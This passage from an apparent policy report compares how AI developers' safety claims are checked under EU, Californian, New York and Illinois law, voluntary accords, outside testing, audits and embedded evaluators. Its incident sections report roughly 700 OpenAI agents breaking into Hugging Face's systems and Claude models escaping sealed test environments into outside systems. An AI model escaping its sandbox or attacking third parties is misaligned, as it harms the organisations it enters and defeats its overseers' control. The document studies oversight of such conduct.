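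Under the Code, a signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It also explains how the developer identified, measured and reduced each risk, and includes any reports from outside evaluators.

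To support the claim about biological weapons, the developer would have to supply the test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the testers' questions and the model's replies. The AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are too few to estimate how often a model gives dangerous help, but they can show that a test was too easy. The developer draws the sample itself, so this is not independent verification. The public may see only a summary of the report.

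The AI Office's full powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Four articles of the Act set out what can follow a doubtful answer:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information, with a deadline.
- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
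- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101** sets fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a demand, ignores the demand or refuses access to its model.

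An incomplete answer can carry as large a penalty as a false one. This closes a gap left by voluntary surveys, where a company with something to hide can leave a question blank.

The AI Office does not have to test every model, however, and it can use its power to check compliance only when the documents leave doubt, which a well-written report might never do. Bengio and colleagues judged in late 2025 that it was too early to know whether the Code and similar schemes would achieve their aims.

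### California

The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

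The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. A large developer has to do the following:

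1. Publish a framework describing how it manages these risks, follow it, and review it every year.
2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risks from using models inside the company.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

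The claim about biological weapons would appear in the second of these documents. The developer can black out details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years. The full text gives an investigator something to compare with the published version.

The law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely believed that the test had taken place, but never asked anyone, might meet the first condition and fail the second. The law therefore covers some self-deception as well as deliberate lies.

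SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the documents the law requires. Its wording appears broad enough to cover a false answer about that risk on the G7 form or in the Future of Life Institute's survey. If the courts read it that way, a developer could face a penalty under California law for false answers to questionnaires that carry no penalties of their own.

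Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A large developer can also be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but does not specify which tests to run or which results should stop a release.

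SB 53 also creates no inspectors. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law does not empower it to test a model or enter a company's premises. The Attorney General would normally need a reason to suspect a false claim before looking for evidence.

An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. Unlike the False Claims Act, which covers defence contractors, SB 53 gives a whistleblower no share of the penalty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a late change to the bill removed contractors from these protections, so a freelance tester who knew that a test never happened would have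 less protection than an employee.

The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text of SB 53, for example, a company must report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. Officials will therefore hear little about near misses, which could have warned them earlier.

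From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. A low total will be hard to interpret because it could mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies failed to report them. Some problems will also fall outside the definition of an incident.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since largely followed it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, covering published frameworks, model reports, risk assessments for state officials and incident reports.

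New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds what the law firm Cooley (2026) calls registration-style disclosures, and developers must name a contact and help pay for the system. Registration gives officials a list of the companies that owe them a report, so they can notice when a report is missing. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York does not require an independent audit.

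Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before this duty begins. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

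According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

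To check the claim about biological weapons, the auditor could ask for the dated test results and compare the tested version of the model with the released one. This should reveal whether the test took place, but it might not reveal that the test was too easy, because the audit checks compliance with the company's framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", an auditor may have to accept a test that an expert in biological weapons would consider worthless.

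The Illinois audit also resembles Gujarat's old system, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. Illinois has the developer hire the auditor instead of assigning one at random, as Gujarat's reformed system does. A rule against financial interests stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year.

Federal policy relies on companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to self-police. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might examine the claim about biological weapons, but the accord sets no penalty for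 a company that makes a false claim or dismisses its auditor.

### The same claim under each scheme

The table follows the claim that a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons and found the result below its threshold.

| Scheme | Who sees the claim | Who may check it | Maximum penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 questionnaire | The public | Nobody under the scheme | None under the scheme |
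| EU Code and AI Act | The AI Office in full; the public may see a summary | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The public, in summary | The Attorney General, by investigating or suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public, in summary | The Attorney General, by investigating or suing | $1 million, then $3 million |
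| Illinois, SB 315 | The public, in summary; the auditor | An auditor every year from 2028; the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | The company's auditor, if it asks | The company's auditor | None under the accord |

The size of the penalty matters most where checks are rare. California defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the state's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

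Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion and would gain $5 million by skipping a proper test and releasing its model sooner. In California, one violation would cost it $1 million at most, so lying would pay even if the company were certain to be caught. In the EU the maximum fine would be $300 million. If the company expected to pay that much when caught, lying would stop paying once the chance of getting caught rose above

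5 / 300 ≈ 1.7%,

or about 1 in 60.

Fines are often below the maximum, though a company that has made several false statements could be fined for each one. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer might cost a developer far more than $1 million. SB 53 probably depends more on embarrassment than on its fines. Embarrassment may work on a company with a reputation for safety to protect, but less well on one whose customers do not care about safety.

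### Disclosure first, or audits at once

SB 53's preamble gives one argument for starting with disclosure. The California legislature noted that the leading developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Requiring everyone to publish the same kinds of document lets a state learn about the industry's practices before deciding what they should be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53's supporters regard it as a first step.

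Auditors also need standards, and AI has few settled ones. Bengio and colleagues point to a lack of clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, or for linking what a model can do to the harm it might cause. If a state required audits before anyone had agreed on what makes a good test, auditors might only check paperwork, and a clean report could give the public false confidence.

This argument is strong against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe, but much weaker against asking them to confirm what a company says it did. Even without an agreed measure of acceptable risk, an auditor can find out whether the biological weapons test took place, who ran it and on which version of the model.

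A third argument for waiting is the shortage of qualified assessors, which helped to stop outside assessment of defence contractors. But AI has far fewer companies to audit. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 with safety frameworks in late 2025, and some of those may not meet the state laws' thresholds for size and computing power. People who can judge a test for biological weapons are scarce, but a dozen audits a year should not require many of them. A company with revenue above $500 million can also afford an audit more easily than a small machine shop can.

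Supporters of early audits can also argue that the harm from a false report may be irreversible. A regulator that discovers an inflated hygiene score can order a hospital to clean its wards, but if a developer falsely claims to have tested a model and the model then helps someone kill thousands of people, a later penalty does not undo the damage. Past conduct also gives some reason to doubt developers' self-reports. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on protecting their models from theft, which outsiders can rarely observe.

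Cooley interprets the Illinois law as reflecting the view that companies' accounts of their own governance need external verification. But developers in Illinois will publish claims for a year before the first audits. If they describe their testing more cautiously in 2028 than in 2027, officials won't know whether the testing got worse or developers became more honest. Auditing a few claims in the first year would have given officials a baseline.

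A state could check what developers report without auditing everything. Officials could choose a few claims at random from each company's reports and ask independent experts to repeat the tests behind them. The companies would not know in advance which claims the experts would check, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them. England's health regulator inspected a random sample of trusts, but sampling companies makes little sense when there are only about a dozen developers.

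## What independent checks of AI developers have found

Governments' legal powers to check AI developers are mostly new or not yet in effect, so most outside checks have happened because the developer agreed to them.

An outsider who doubts a developer's claim that its model gives little help with biological weapons can retest the model or read the developer's test reports and judge whether they support the claim. Retesting can reveal a wrong result, but a reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct result. If the model later does help someone build a weapon, the outsider can investigate how that happened. An investigator knows that something went wrong but can start only after the harm has occurred.

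### Testing the model again

In September 2025 Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute access to an early version of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute recorded the terms in a comparison of how eight companies arrange outside tests. The testers looked for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as a model trying to preserve itself or noticing that it is in a test. They also changed key features of their test scenarios to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

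British taxpayers fund the UK institute, so it does not depend on Anthropic for money. Anthropic's outside testers could publish their own reports, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. They also sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own results for the early and final versions of the model. The comparison matters because a developer can change a model after outsiders have tested it.

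A developer normally describes its tests and their results in a *system card* published with a new model. Anthropic wrote the summary of the outside testers' key findings in its system card, so a reader who compares that summary with the rest of the card is comparing two accounts by Anthropic. The tests added outside evidence, but readers cannot tell from the summary alone whether the testers agreed with Anthropic's account.

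Other developers offered different terms, as the table shows.

| Developer and model | Deepest access for outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Who could publish the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without safety training or filters | 2–3 weeks | Testers, after company review; no approval needed for separate tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model with its safety filters off | 3–5 weeks | Google DeepMind wrote the reports |
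| xAI, Grok-4 | A version without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated | Testers, without approval, once the model was public |

Much of this information comes from the companies' survey answers, so the terms of the outside checks are partly self-reported too. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, which makes it hard to ask the testers whether they agree. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud models it examined.

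OpenAI had the final say over which parts of its testers' reports appeared in its system cards. The nonprofit METR also published its full report on GPT-5, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's excerpts.

Another weakness is timing. Outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had begun using the model widely within the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because a model could do harm inside the company long before release. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and that a model may recognise a test. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the more extensive work it recommends, but the Hugging Face incident described below supports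 its point about timing.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one.

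A review that METR (2026) published in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model, which was also a self-report.

METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, for several reasons:

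- The survey had a small sample and offered answers that were not detailed enough.
- The framing of the questions could have affected the answers, and earlier METR research had found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
- Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, before automating it fully.

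One miscounted answer changes the result more in a small survey than in a large one. If 8 of 10 people answer "no" and 2 leave the question blank, counting one blank as a "no" raises the minimum share of "no" answers from 80% to 90% without any new evidence.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had used only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The review therefore confirmed Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument, which is more useful to know than that the two organisations agreed.

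METR had much more access for its next assessment. From mid-August to late October 2026, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

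METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" how much development was accelerating. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated R&D.

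A safety regulator would expect an error in this direction, because the report understated a worrying trend. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors might have welcomed news of faster progress, so a wish to look good does not obviously explain the error.

METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

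Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a good reason not to publish them, but METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

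A review of a developer's report also tends to cover the subject the developer chose. METR chose a broader subject for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### Investigating an incident

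In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI and outside investigators each published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traced the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not planned to release. Outside tests of models awaiting release could therefore have missed the prototype. OpenAI investigated what the agents did, why its safeguards failed and how to prevent a repeat. It hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

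*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) had a narrower scope: how the agents behaved and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 detailed records of what individual agents did.

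The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. Its staff commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by their main conclusions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where they noted it.

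Independent checks of the Hugging Face hacking incident mainly added information about its scale. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, whereas people had previously believed that only one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not confirm OpenAI's report as a whole. They did not see that report before publication, and their task did not cover its claims, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had also used some of their work in its own analysis, so where the two reports agree, the agreement may reflect one shared finding rather than two independent ones.

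Time and data were further limits. The original plan allowed only two days at OpenAI. The company invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together and then to supply a fuller set of records. Until the third visit, they had mistaken the name of an important agent for a phase of a project. Even the fuller data left out a small part of the relevant activity. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems whose output, Greenblatt later wrote, was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes his comments. (Its publisher is suing OpenAI.)

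The investigators were unusually open about another source of pressure, METR's need for good relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Even an unpaid investigator may therefore have a reason to be gentle, because the company controls access to the next investigation.

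In 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered outside organisations' systems. METR was investigating these incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but a lawsuit could produce evidence that a voluntary investigation cannot, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private.

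### Scoring companies on public evidence

Researchers who haven't been invited in by a developer have to rely on public information. In 2023, several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned those commitments into a scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

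OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. The commitments were often vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. They also criticised the White House scheme for including no way to monitor the companies or inform the public of their progress.

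Apple's score of 13% means that the public evidence earned it 13% of the available credit, not that it kept only 13% of its commitments. If that evidence is accurate, Apple's true score could be anywhere from 13% to 100%, and OpenAI's from 83% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone cannot prove that OpenAI did more. Where the evidence is a company's own statement, the true score could even be lower than the published one.

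A company's silence about a safety test is some evidence that it didn't run the test, and that evidence is stronger when companies that run the test usually publish the results. Suppose 50 of 100 companies run the test, and 40 of those 50 publish the results. Of the 60 silent companies, 10 ran the test, so the chance that a silent company ran it is about 17%. If only 10 of the 50 had published, 40 of the 90 silent companies would have run the test, or about 44%.

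Companies have better reasons to keep their security secret than their test results, so a missing test report is a worse sign than a missing description of security. This may partly explain companies' low scores for protecting their models from theft, since some may have had good protection that they did not want to describe. METR had better grounds for drawing a conclusion from silence in May, when it relied partly on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. Many people outside Anthropic could use the model, and any of them who had achieved this would have had reason to announce it.

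### How much an auditor takes on trust

A check that uses private information can still rely heavily on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. The auditor takes less for granted at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor takes on the company's word | Feasible in January 2026? |
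|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information about the system and the company around it | Yes, at the peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across the company's systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | No |

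To check the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might run its own test but accept the company's assurance that it had supplied the right model and had no worse results on file. An AAL-2 auditor might search the test records and interview the testers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the company had forged convincing records or hidden a more dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They call for research to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1 in its access to private data and staff. But it focused on the speed of AI research, and AAL-2 requires a broader look at the company.

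An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, which could make AI audits more accurate, as random re-checks did for Gujarat's pollution readings. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably gain work if governments followed the paper's advice.

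### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down and committed the company to stronger outside assessment. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer and can follow a model's training and talk to staff before the model is finished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month.

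Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

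Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

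OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets their terms beside METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Main task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model designs; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects which staff it can interview |
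| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

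Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praises the choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, but argues that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

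The limits on conversations with staff may matter most. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask it to approve more. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read messages on OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

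If an employee tells Apollo Research that a manager ignored a warning about a model, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but a statement that depends on OpenAI's attestation is close to another self-report.

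Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, so even if the company's account is correct, his former colleagues may hesitate to help future investigators.

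Confidentiality is the companies' strongest argument for restrictions, since details of how they train models could help competitors or criminals. Transluce's agreement partly addresses this by letting OpenAI ask for redactions in the public report, while the full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on the redacted evidence, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should also receive the full report in some cases.

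Cost is harder to settle because most of the evaluators are small nonprofits. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in a CNBC interview that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. METR relies on donations. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing. Even with enough money, the evaluators might not have enough people. METR had already declined to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity, and by November it had taken on work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

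**Independence** is the third concern, because the developers choose who assesses them. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, although it says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's fees may matter little to a company of Accenture's size, but Accenture still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

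Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment.

Evaluators have tried to fix some of these problems through their contracts. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December 2026, and it has promised to publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and to explain how the refusals affected its conclusions.
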